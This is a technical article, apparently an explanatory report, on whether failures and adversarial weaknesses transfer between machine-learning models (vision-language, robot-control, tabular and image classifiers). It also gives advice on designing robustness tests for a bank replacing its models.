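The worst corruptions were largely the same across the four developer lines, but that doesn't show whether the models fail on the same questions. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 17,056 questions about ordinary photographs from the A-OKVQA dataset. They asked each question three times and counted a failure only if the model was wrong every time, which removes many chance errors.

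The overlap score for each pair of models is the number of questions that both failed divided by the number that at least one failed. The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.37. Two models that each failed 15% of the questions independently would score 0.08. At that failure rate, a score of 0.35 corresponds to a κ of about 0.43, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete.

Hou and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the failures into 12 types, such as counting or reading text. When two models failed the same question, their failures had the same type 71% to 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5 saw the question each time and may have based the type partly on it. The paper also doesn't report how often the types would match by chance. If 80% of all failures were of one type, two unrelated models would match at least 64% of the time.

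Much of the overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for any model. A small predictor given only the picture and the question predicted each model's failures with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. A single predictor for all three models did about as well as a separate one for each. Photographs that one vision-language model misinterprets are therefore a good starting point for testing another.

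Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *AMVICC*, looked for shared weaknesses across a larger gap, between 11 models that answer questions about pictures and three that generate pictures. The two kinds of model can't receive the same input, so the researchers matched the content. For example, they asked the first kind whether a dog in a photograph was facing right, and the second kind to draw a dog looking to the right. They called a category a failure if accuracy was below 80%. These are average accuracies for five of the nine categories:

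| Category | Number of questions | Answering questions | Generating pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24 | 75.2% | 63.9% |
| Position | 32 | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| Orientation | 30 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Written text | 14 | 82.4% | 64.3% |
| Viewpoint | 18 | 77.8% | 87.0% |

Both kinds of model were weak at counting, position and orientation. All three generators failed on written text, while most of the other models passed. But each category had so few questions that one answer can decide whether a model passes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 11 of its 14 text pictures right and would have passed with 12. The results were also compared only by category, so they support testing any new model on counting and position, but not reusing the specific cases that another model failed.

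Only Grok 4 failed on colour. It also scored just 40% to 50% on orientation, counting and position, which is no better than guessing between two options. A fault in how the researchers ran or graded the model could explain these results, so the colour test needs repeating before the failure can be treated as a weakness unique to Grok 4.

### A distraction that breaks only two models

Robot-control models provide clearer evidence of failures that don't carry over. These models take camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and produce movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 40 simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths.

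In one disturbance, the researchers left the instruction intact but added one, two or three distracting clauses. A single clause was enough to make two of the seven models fail almost every time. The table compares them with two others, and with the mildest JPEG compression of the camera images:

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | AVA-VLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 92.5% | 95.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
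| Mild JPEG compression | 70.0% | 61.0% | 50.5% | 74.5% |
| One distracting clause | 0.5% | 1.5% | 55.5% | 69.0% |

The compression row suggests a problem with the baseline. Compression this mild is almost invisible, yet it lowered every model's score in the table by more than 20 points, and many other mild disturbances had a similar effect. The disturbed runs may have differed from the undisturbed ones in some way besides the disturbance, so it is safer to compare disturbances with each other. Compared with other disturbances, the distracting clause did little harm to UniVLA and π0.5, while the collapse of the other two models is still as striking.

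Other language tests would not have revealed OpenVLA-OFT's weakness to the distracting clause. It succeeded 61.0% of the time with mildly paraphrased instructions and 66.5% with a few typing errors. UniVLA tolerated that clause, but mild motion blur in the camera images cut its success rate to 4.0%, compared with 56.0% for OpenVLA-OFT with the same blur. All seven models shared some weaknesses. Covering part of the camera's view was the most damaging disturbance on average, leaving each model with between 23% and 44% of its undisturbed success rate.

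### The same rows read as numbers or as text

The bank could also paste a table of loans into a language model's prompt and ask for a prediction. A tree ensemble receives the same rows as numbers in fixed columns and never uses the column names. A language model reads the names, the values and their order, so each can affect its answer.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured this with artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. They changed only the presentation of the rows given to GPT-4o-mini and recorded how much its average error moved, in either direction:

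| Change | 10 examples in the prompt | 500 examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X0" becomes "First_Variable", and so on | 26.1% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Columns in another order | 3.5% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Rows in another order | 34.0% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| JSON instead of sentences | 5.7% | 5.8% | 23.8% |

Renaming the columns moved the error by 82% when the values had a different distribution. Conventional table models are unaffected by such changes or vary only slightly, as they would with a different random seed. Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini much less sensitive to names but more sensitive to format, so these tests are still needed. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

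Unlike the names in that experiment, real variable names carry information, and a newer study shows that language models use it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same rows from 20 scientific datasets to XGBoost, a random forest, TabPFN and five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in *Variable names provide priors*. With five examples, the language models had R² values of 0.18 to 0.43, while the three table models had values close to zero. With 100 examples, the two groups were about equal, with medians of 0.87 and 0.85.

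The researchers then changed the names to see how much of the language models' advantage came from them. These are the changes in median R² with five examples, compared with giving no names:

| Column names | Change in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.34 |
| Correct, but with the values rescaled | +0.23 |
| Shuffled among the columns | +0.05 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.06 |

Renaming a column is harmless for a tree ensemble but can remove useful information from a language model. A wrong name can even be worse than no name. In separate tasks where the examples could not show which of two inputs played which role, swapping their names reversed the relation the models predicted. If someone at the bank swaps the headings "income" and "monthly debt" but leaves the columns in place, XGBoost will predict as before, while a language model with few examples may treat high earners as risky. This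 risk shrinks as the model gets more examples. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04 to R².

Tabular foundation models fall between the two. Liu and colleagues found that TabPFN was "still not immune" to irrelevant changes, although it is designed to ignore them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that row order cannot affect TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 or Mitra, except through rounding errors. Column order can affect the first two, but Mitra treats the columns as an unordered set. Across 48 datasets, reordering rows or columns left at least 99.5% of Mitra's predicted classes the same. Renumbering the classes, for example by coding "repaid" as 1 instead of 0, changed about 4% of its predictions.

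A tester who tries only a few random column orders may miss the order that breaks a language model. *The Power of Order* (2026) searched for the most damaging order and reports that reordering a table without changing its meaning consistently made answers worse, across several datasets and families of language models. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tried five random column orders on a model that uses a language model to summarise rows. It found no significant difference in overall performance, which can stay the same even when individual predictions change.

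### A separate test for every input route

The bank should test every way that content reaches a model. If letters arrive both as text and as scans, a good result on text doesn't show that the model handles scans well, even when it transcribes them perfectly. The simplest test is to take letters that the model has already handled correctly as text, give it the same letters as scans at the resolution the bank uses, and compare the proposed remedies. For tables pasted into a prompt, the bank should reorder the rows and columns, change the format and try a wrong heading.

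Testing also needs to combine the formats. In REST, problems that mixed text and image were sometimes harder than the same problems in either form alone. InternVL3-2B solved 52.1% of the arithmetic problems as text and 53.1% as images, but only 40.3% when they were split between the two. Chen and colleagues changed only one thing at a time in their robot tests and left combinations to future work.

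Separate tests can also hide a failure when one input makes up for the other. Suppose a customer sends a typed letter of complaint with a photograph of a bank statement, and both show the disputed amount. The model may pass a test with a blurred photograph by reading the amount in the letter, and a test with a typing error in the letter by reading the amount in the photograph. Only a test with both faults would show what the model does when neither source is reliable. The bank should also add cases in which the letter and the statement give different amounts, where the model should point out the conflict.

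## Judging in advance whether a failure will carry over

The bank may have to choose a model before it can test it fully, for example because a supplier gives access only after the bank signs a contract. It then has to judge, from what it knows about the old and new models, which of the old model's failures to expect again. That depends on why models share failures in the first place. Researchers have offered at least five explanations:

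| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Both models learned the same shortcut from similar training data | Failures carry over between architectures, but less often when the training data differ |
| Both learned patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to alter | Deliberate changes carry over between any models that learned the same patterns, even from separate samples of data |
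| One model descends from the other, or both have a common parent | Failures carry over unless later training removes them |
| Their internal representations are similar | Failures carry over even between unrelated models, if they arrange what they have learned in the same way |
| They turn their representations into a prediction in the same way | A test aimed at that step breaks both models, even if the rest of their design differs |

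Several of these can be true at once, and an overlap in errors rarely shows which ones are. Spiro, for example, lists shared training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes of the correlated forecasts from three developers' models. Those models probably have all three in common, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them caused it. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful.

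### Patterns that predict well but are easy to alter

The main evidence for shared shortcuts is that changing the training images lowered κ between image classifiers more than changing the architecture did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a related explanation for adversarial examples. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one too faint for people to notice. If two models learn the same faint pattern, a change that reverses it will fool both.

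The paper defines these patterns for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Suppose two features both equal +1 on passports (y = +1) and −1 on identity cards (y = −1), so both averages are 1. If the attacker can move the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 2, the first average falls to 0.8 and the second to −1, which means the second feature now indicates the wrong document. A classifier that relies on the second feature will be accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can easily make it misclassify them.

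To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly, so that an existing network assigned it to some other class, and then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the resulting collection looks almost entirely mislabelled. They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
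|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every cat is labelled "dog" in training, a network that learns from visible shapes will classify cats as dogs in the test and score badly. A score of 43.7% means that the network learned a good deal about the real classes from the faint changes alone.

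Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that attacks carry over when models learn the same fragile features.

The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial changes that did not carry over and from which new networks could not learn. If a failure doesn't carry over, it may be of this kind, and the two models may still share other weaknesses. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the separation between fragile and meaningful features, argues that the two are entangled, and uses this to build adversarial examples that carry over well.

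### Why shared data may not be enough

Two networks trained on the same data can be open to different attacks, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. We wouldn't expect this if the networks' weaknesses came only from fragile features in the data. Their explanation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One of their small networks represents seven classes in two dimensions, each as an arrow in a plane. Seven arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. An attacker can exploit these side effects, but the same attack works on a second network only if the second network's arrows are arranged similarly.

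The researchers trained pairs of these networks that differed only in their random starting point, and varied how the inputs were related:

| Artificial training data | Adversarial changes that carried over |
|---|---|
| Evidence for each class appears independently | 5% |
| Evidence for classes appears in pairs | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to appear together | 98% |

Both networks in every pair had the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of data. In the first row, many arrangements of the arrows worked equally well, so each network learned its own arrangement. In the last row, the data allowed essentially one good arrangement. Shared data therefore led to shared weaknesses only when it forced the networks towards the same arrangement.

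These were tiny networks with artificial inputs. In vision transformers trained on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues found that classes were arranged similarly across random starting points, which would favour transfer. They also present superposition as sufficient, but not necessary, to cause adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports a causal link in both directions in small models, but tested only one direction in a ResNet-18 because no method existed for controlling superposition in a real network.

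Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured what happens in ordinary image classifiers. They compared 69 models trained on ImageNet, all with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and separately trained many versions of a ResNet-50 and of a small vision transformer. They report transfer on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to percentages, the typical rates are:

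| Difference between the two models | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as how it alters or labels images | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 15% | 15% |

Attacks usually failed to carry over between architectures, even when the models were trained on the same dataset and had similar accuracy. The last row somewhat overstates the effect of architecture, because those models also differed in parts of their training. Among 13 design choices, the basic type of network mattered most for transfer. First-layer design and input image size mattered about as much as better-known choices such as the type of normalisation.

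Training data mattered more than architecture for distorted pictures, so the bank should give it more weight when the failure is a blurred photograph. Architecture should get more weight when somebody designed the photograph to fool the old model. However, Hwang and colleagues found that when such attacks carried over readily between models, those models also tended to misclassify the same unaltered pictures.

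### When two networks compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that a change can carry over to another model if it is made to the input, but usually not if it is made to a model's representation, the list of numbers the model computes from the input.

Two document classifiers might each represent a photograph with two numbers. Classifier A stores (3, 1) and uses the first number as its score for "passport". Classifier B stores the same numbers in the other order, (1, 3), and uses the second. Both give a score of 3. If somebody alters the photograph so that A stores (1, 1), B will also store (1, 1), and both scores fall to 1. But if somebody instead subtracts 2 directly from the first number stored in each classifier, A's score falls to 1 while B's stays at 3.

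The general argument has four steps:

1. A network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a representation of H numbers and w is a list of H weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same answer to every input.
2. Any change to the input therefore does exactly the same harm to both.
3. Adding a change δ to the representation moves the first network's answer by w · δ, but the second's by w · (Qδ). For a given size, the most damaging δ points along w. The second network then feels only the fraction w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ of the effect, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. At 60 degrees that is half, and at 90 degrees it is nothing, as in the example. Beyond 90 degrees the change helps the second network.
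4. If Q is a random rotation, cos θ behaves like one coordinate of a randomly chosen arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is small when H is large. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)).

When H = 4,096, about 1.2% of the effect survives on average, and what survives is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least a tenth survives, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

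To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They took 20 pictures from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They built the change against one, three, five or seven of the networks, then tried it on the others. Changes to the pictures worked about as often on the other networks as on those they were built against, or slightly less often. When the researchers instead changed the representation at a later layer, success on the other networks fell sharply. Changes at the first layer occasionally carried over in part, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much. Making the change larger or building it against more networks did not improve transfer.

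They found the same broad pattern in language and vision-language models. Changes to text carried over between models more easily than changes to representations, unless the models' representations were closely aligned.

Common ancestry can produce that alignment. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of one language model on different examples and compared their representations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, was above 0.9 for every pair of versions. For independently developed language models, it was below 0.05. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and often changes them only a little, which would explain why fine-tuned models inherit the parent's failures.

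### Where the argument falls short

The proof that input changes carry over is circular, because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function. Such networks must fail on the same photographs, whether altered, blurred or ordinary. No two of the bank's models compute the same function, and the proof doesn't establish how often failures carry over between networks that agree on most photographs but not all. Two accurate networks can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still react differently to a small change, as the BiT network and the vision transformer did.

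The ten ResNet-18 networks don't fill this gap, because they had the same architecture and training data, and Hwang and colleagues also found high transfer in that case. The permitted changes may have been large as well. The limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was a quarter of the range.

The second assumption, that representations differ by a random rotation, is also unrealistic, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. In the middle of a ReLU network, most rotations would change what the network computes, because each unit treats its own number separately, but storing the same numbers in a different order would not. If the order is random, the average fraction of the effect that survives is the square of the mean weight divided by the mean of the squared weights. If half the weights are 1 and half are 3, that is 80%, compared with 1.2% for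 a random rotation. If the weights average zero, almost none of the effect survives. The 1.2% is therefore not an estimate for real models, and the experiments are better evidence that changes to representations seldom carry over.

It is also not always clear what counts as a change to the input. Gupta and colleagues treat a picture as the input when an image classifier receives it, but as closer to a change in representation when a vision-language model does. A tester would need to know how the model handles pictures internally before using this distinction to predict whether a failure will carry over.

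Two models can be vulnerable to the same input changes even if one's representation is a rotated version of the other's. Stevinson and colleagues prove, for their simple networks, that rotating the representation leaves the most damaging input changes the same. A tester who compares stored numbers position by position could therefore find nothing in common between two models that are open to the same attacks. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, some independently developed language models had very low cosine similarity but scored as high as 0.99 on a measure that ignores rotation.

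Changes to a model's representations rarely carry over to other models, but this does not protect the bank, because its customers and any forgers can change only the input. The finding matters more to a tester with full access to a model, because any damaging changes the tester might find inside it are likely to reveal something about that model alone.

### Equal accuracy, different methods

The last explanation concerns the final step, in which a model turns its representation into a prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* examines this step in three models with almost the same accuracy across 49 datasets (85.4% for TabPFNv2, 86.4% for TabICLv2 and 86.0% for Mitra).

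TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave roughly as if they take a weighted vote, in which each labelled row in the context votes for its own class and rows that the model treats as more relevant get more weight. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the rows of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The two rules can give different predictions. Suppose borrowers who repaid have positions 1, 2 and 9 on some scale, borrowers who defaulted have positions 6, 7 and 8, and a new applicant is at 8.8. A vote that gives most weight to the nearest row predicts repayment. The class averages are 4 for repayment and 7 for default, so the nearest-average rule predicts default.

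The researchers checked the rules by intervening in the models. When they made TabPFNv2 give every context row equal weight at the layer where the vote takes place, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. The rules also failed when swapped between models. Class averages computed from TabPFNv2's final representations were right only 52.3% of the time, and a vote based on TabICLv2's attention weights was right 47.0% of the time. The rules are still approximations, since the vote alone was about five percentage points less accurate than either TabPFNv2 or Mitra.

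If the final step determined which failures models share, TabPFNv2 and Mitra should fail together and TabICLv2 should differ. The researchers altered the data in several ways on 24 datasets and measured the loss of accuracy, including that of XGBoost and an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | Mitra | TabICLv2 | XGBoost | Neural network |
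|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each value by its rank in the column | 8.0 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Flip the labels of the most central context rows | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Weaken the strongest patterns across columns and strengthen the weakest | 8.3 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

When column values were replaced with their ranks, the models' prediction rules did not predict which ones would lose accuracy. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, which use different rules, both lost a lot, while Mitra lost almost none although it uses the same voting rule as TabPFNv2. The researchers attribute Mitra's result to its preprocessing, which already converts values to their position in the column. Incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 200,000 become the lowest, middle and highest values whether Mitra receives the incomes or the ranks 1, 2 and 3. TabPFNv2 also uses a converted copy of the columns, but together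 with the original values, which the test changes.

XGBoost's loss of 7.6 points makes the rank test harder to interpret, because a tree depends almost entirely on the order of the values, which ranks preserve. A cube-root transformation also preserves order, and it did not lower XGBoost's score. The rank test may therefore have changed more than the spacing between values. For example, if the researchers ranked the context rows and the new rows separately, the same income could have rank 400 among 800 context rows and rank 100 among 200 new ones. Mitra's small loss would then mean that its preprocessing also brought the two sets of ranks back to a common scale, so the cause of XGBoost's loss needs checking.

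Flipping the labels of central rows hurt all three foundation models, but that isn't evidence of a shared rule either. Wrong labels can harm any model that learns from them, and XGBoost lost more than any of the three. In the third row of the table, XGBoost and the neural network lost the most, though neither votes over context rows. The two voting models lost similar amounts and TabICLv2 lost less, but the uncertainty ranges of the three foundation models overlap widely.

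The bank should ask suppliers about preprocessing as well as the model. Two products built on the same tabular foundation model could fail on different rows if one supplier converts columns to ranks and the other doesn't.

### Questions that change the expectation

All five explanations require the two models to have something in common. The bank's XGBoost loan model and its language model have different data, no common ancestor and no common representation, so none of the explanations is a reason to expect one model's failure in the other. Across input types, research can show at most that the same rule of thumb holds separately among table models, among image models and among language models.

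*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that, on tables, the errors of a random forest and XGBoost were highly correlated, and so were those of two neural networks. It also found that correlations were more widespread among fine-tuned language models that classified text than among image classifiers. The texts and images came from different tasks, so this doesn't show that language models are more alike in general.

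The table below lists questions the bank can ask about two models that take the same type of input. Where the table names several input types, researchers tested each one separately.

| Question | If the answer is yes, transfer is | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Does one model descend from the other, or do they have a common parent? | More likely | Language models only |
| Did both models learn from the same data? | More likely for accidental damage, less certain for adversarial changes | Damage: images only. Adversarial changes: images and tables |
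| Do they have the same architecture? | More likely | Images, tables and language models |
| Did somebody build the failing input against one of the models? | Less likely on average, with large exceptions | Images and tables |
| Do they preprocess their inputs differently, for example by resizing images or ranking columns? | Less likely | Images and tables |
| Does the change act on a representation instead of the input? | Much less likely, unless the representations align closely | Images, language models and vision-language models |
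| Are both models more accurate than average? | More likely | Language models only |
| Do they turn representations into predictions in the same way? | Not clearly more or less likely | Tables only |

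## Choosing tests for a new model, step by step

The questions at the end of the last section help the bank decide which of an old model's failures to try first, but they can't show how often the new model fails. The bank has to test for that. The same seven steps work for any kind of model, although the changes and the searches differ:

1. List the failures that would matter, and set a limit for each before testing.
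2. List the changes that can happen to an input in use and that leave the right answer the same.
3. Choose search methods that can run on the model.
4. Run the test on a model that should fail it.
5. Run several methods on the new model and keep the worst result for each input.
6. Report the results by kind and severity of change.
7. Repeat everything when the model changes.

The people who deal with a model's answers are best placed to write the first list, because they know how much harm each mistake does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) also uses an AI system's risks to choose its tests, in the specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. Setting limits early prevents the common temptation to loosen them after seeing the results. For example, a bank that wants to use a model can easily decide, after seeing a loss of 12 percentage points, that 15 would have been acceptable.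 The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) therefore requires testers to fix the threshold beforehand.

The same draft describes two ways to list changes. Testers can start from the intended use, for example by asking where customers photograph their documents and in what light. They can also start from failures staff have already seen. The draft calls for testing each change alone and in meaningful combinations. Ten kinds of change make 45 pairs, so the bank should choose pairs that occur together, such as dim light and sensor noise.

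| Input and model | Valid changes | Usable search | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, tree ensemble | Columns the applicant controls, with dependent columns recomputed | Gradient-free search; rows built against neural networks | Gradient-based search cannot run, which a reader may mistake for a pass |
| Table, neural network or foundation model | The same | Gradient-based search that obeys the domain constraints, then gradient-free search | Invalid rows count as correct answers |
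| Photograph | Blur, dim light, compression, rotation; faint noise added on purpose | Every corruption, starting at low strength because some mild ones do more harm than severe ones of other kinds; gradient-based search on the model itself | Noise built against the old model seldom fools a new architecture |
| Letter | Paraphrase, typing errors, new layout, irrelevant sentences | Fixed edits; gradient-free search over prompts | The edit changes the right answer, or only an untried wording causes the failure |
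| Image and text together | The same content in another form; damage to one input or both | Fixed changes, alone and combined | The undamaged input makes up for the damaged one |

### A model that should fail

If a test finds no failures, the model may be robust or the test may be broken. Running the test on a model with a known weakness helps to tell which. The bank can download a loan-scoring neural network with a known weakness, because Simonetto and colleagues published 70 trained models for each of the five datasets in TabularBench. Their attack lowered the accuracy of one ordinary RLN network on loan data from 68.3% to 0%. If the bank's copy of the attack leaves that network at 60%, the set-up probably has a fault, such as a wrongly scaled column.

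Testing a search on a neural network doesn't show that it works on tree-based models. To check the search for XGBoost, the bank could train a deliberately poor model that relies almost entirely on the loan term, which applicants can choose. A search that can't fool this model is useless for testing the real one. To check a test for a language model, the bank could add a faulty rule to the system prompt, such as "offer a refund whenever the letter mentions a solicitor", and see whether the test finds it.

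Planting several faults is better than planting one, because it shows what share of them the test detects. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier by imitating common programming mistakes. The ordinary test pictures exposed 44 of them. A set of adversarially altered pictures exposed 46, although the alterations had not changed any of the original model's answers. Some faulty versions may have worked as well as the original, so the true detection rates could be higher.

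### When the search fails instead of the model

A gradient-based search works only if the gradient leads towards failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative. New attacks that worked around this problem defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

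A gradient can become uninformative in several ways:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The classifier rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels, so a tiny change usually has no effect | Keep the rounding when scoring the picture, but leave it out when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | The classifier crops each photograph at random, so the gradient differs every time | Average the gradient over many random crops |
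| Extreme confidence | At a margin of 20, confidence is 99.9999998%, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 100%, so the computed slope can be zero | Follow the margin between the scores instead of the probability |

A tester can look for these signs of a failed search:

- Gradient-free search finds failures that gradient-based search missed. The gradient is extra information, so a search that uses it should normally do at least as well.
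- One large step fools the model more often than many small ones.
- Random changes of the permitted size fool the model where the search did not.
- Inputs built against another model do more damage than a direct attack, as happened with TabICL on phishing URLs.
- A larger limit on the change doesn't produce more failures.

The last sign is easy to check. If every pixel can change by half its range, the search can turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle. A classifier must give identical images the same answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common document type. With four equally common types, that limit is 25%, so if the measured robust accuracy is 90%, the search has failed.

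A very good result for every model is also a reason to doubt the test. On TabularBench's malware data, none of the five ordinarily trained networks lost more than two percentage points under attack, and Simonetto and colleagues conclude that all five are robust. But the dataset has 24,222 columns, most of which are involved in every constraint, and the researchers themselves call it challenging to attack. The networks may have held up only because the search found few valid changes. Attacking a deliberately fragile model trained on the same data would help settle the question.

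### The worst result for each input

The tester should count a photograph as a failure if any search fools the model on it, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs correctly, and two searches each fool it on 300 of them, with 100 photographs in both groups. The model has failed on 500 photographs, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Each search alone would give 70%, and so would their average.

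This rule also adds up the mistakes each method makes. If each of ten methods wrongly records a failure on 1% of inputs, and the mistakes are independent, the combined list will wrongly include nearly 10% of inputs. A person should therefore check a sample of the recorded failures. A language model can give different answers to the same letter, so the tester should run the original and the altered letter several times each.

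The worst result applies within one kind and severity of change. A single score across kinds hides the large losses that the bank needs to know about. In experiments by Saxena and colleagues, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on average across 133 kinds and strengths of image change. It lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 13 of them, and 30.5 points in the worst.

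A chart of accuracy by severity can mislead in the same way if it mixes kinds of edit. In Golsefid's tests, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest severity level, mostly because of questions with an impossible premise. Golsefid had assigned these questions to the highest level as a category, not because they changed more of the text, so most of the drop isn't evidence of a weakness to heavily altered text. Golsefid also recorded the severity each edit actually reached, so an edit meant for level 3 that changed only enough text for level 2 counted towards level 2.

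### The trap of inherited test cases

When the bank replaces a model, a test suite made only of the old model's failures can make the new model look better than the old one even when the two are equally good. Suppose each model fails on 500 of 10,000 inputs, and their failures are independent. The new model then fails on 5% of the old model's failures, as it would on any group of inputs chosen without regard to its own errors. On a suite of those 500 inputs, it fails 25 times and scores 95%, while the old model scores 0%. The suite also misses the new model's other 475 failures.

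Even a worse model can look like an improvement. If the new model fails on 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, again independently, it fails on 50 of the 500 and scores 90%.

The score depends on how far the failures overlap. If both models have the same failure rate f, the new model fails on a share f + κ(1 − f) of the inherited suite. These are the results when each model fails on 500 of 10,000 inputs:

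| κ | Inputs that both models fail | New model's score on the inherited suite | Inputs that only one model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 95% | 950 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 76% | 760 |
| 0.4 | 215 | 57% | 570 |
| 0.8 | 405 | 19% | 190 |

The new model is equally reliable in every row, so the suite measures similarity to the old model.

Some public benchmarks have the same property. To make ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected natural photographs and removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote sentences to mislead a language model about whether one text follows from another, and only sentences that succeeded became test questions. The target was BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in later ones. A model used as the filter scores at or near zero by design, so its score can't be compared fairly with another model's. Other models can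 still fail on many of the same examples. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to filter ImageNet-A, classified only about 2% of its photographs correctly.

Filtering also raises the share of mislabelled inputs in the suite, because a correct answer to a mislabelled input counts as a failure. A person should check the labels before the bank reuses the suite.

The bank should keep the old failures, because a new model that repeats one has a real fault. But a good score on them is only weak evidence that the new model is robust. To compare the models, the bank should run both on all 10,000 inputs, or on fresh inputs altered with the kind of change that caused the old failures. It must also repeat every search for failures on the new model.

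A model may need retesting even if its name hasn't changed. According to ISO's draft, moving a neural network to other hardware or lower numerical precision can affect its robustness. New preprocessing, a new system prompt or new context rows for a tabular foundation model are also reasons to test again.

### A second model as a backup

When the two models share few failures, the old failures are a poor test of the new model, but the old model is a better backup. Suppose the bank runs both models on every input and sends disagreements to a clerk. With κ at 0, the clerk sees 475 of the new model's 500 failures. With κ at 0.8, the clerk sees 95, plus any shared failures on which the models gave different wrong answers.

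The bank should measure this overlap on the inputs for which it needs the backup. Two document classifiers might each fail on 40% of very poor photographs. If κ is 0.67, as it was between a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on sketches, the backup also fails on 80% of the photographs that the main model gets wrong. This overlap can't be inferred from their accuracy on clear photographs. An attacker who knows about both models can also target both at once.

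A check that uses different information may help more than another classifier. Passports carry a printed machine-readable code that gives the document type and includes check digits, which are calculated from other characters. If blur makes the code unreadable, the check digits will usually fail to match, so the system can ask for another photograph. For the loan model, the instalment formula provides a similar independent check on whether a row is possible, but not on whether the borrower will repay.

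### What a clean run shows

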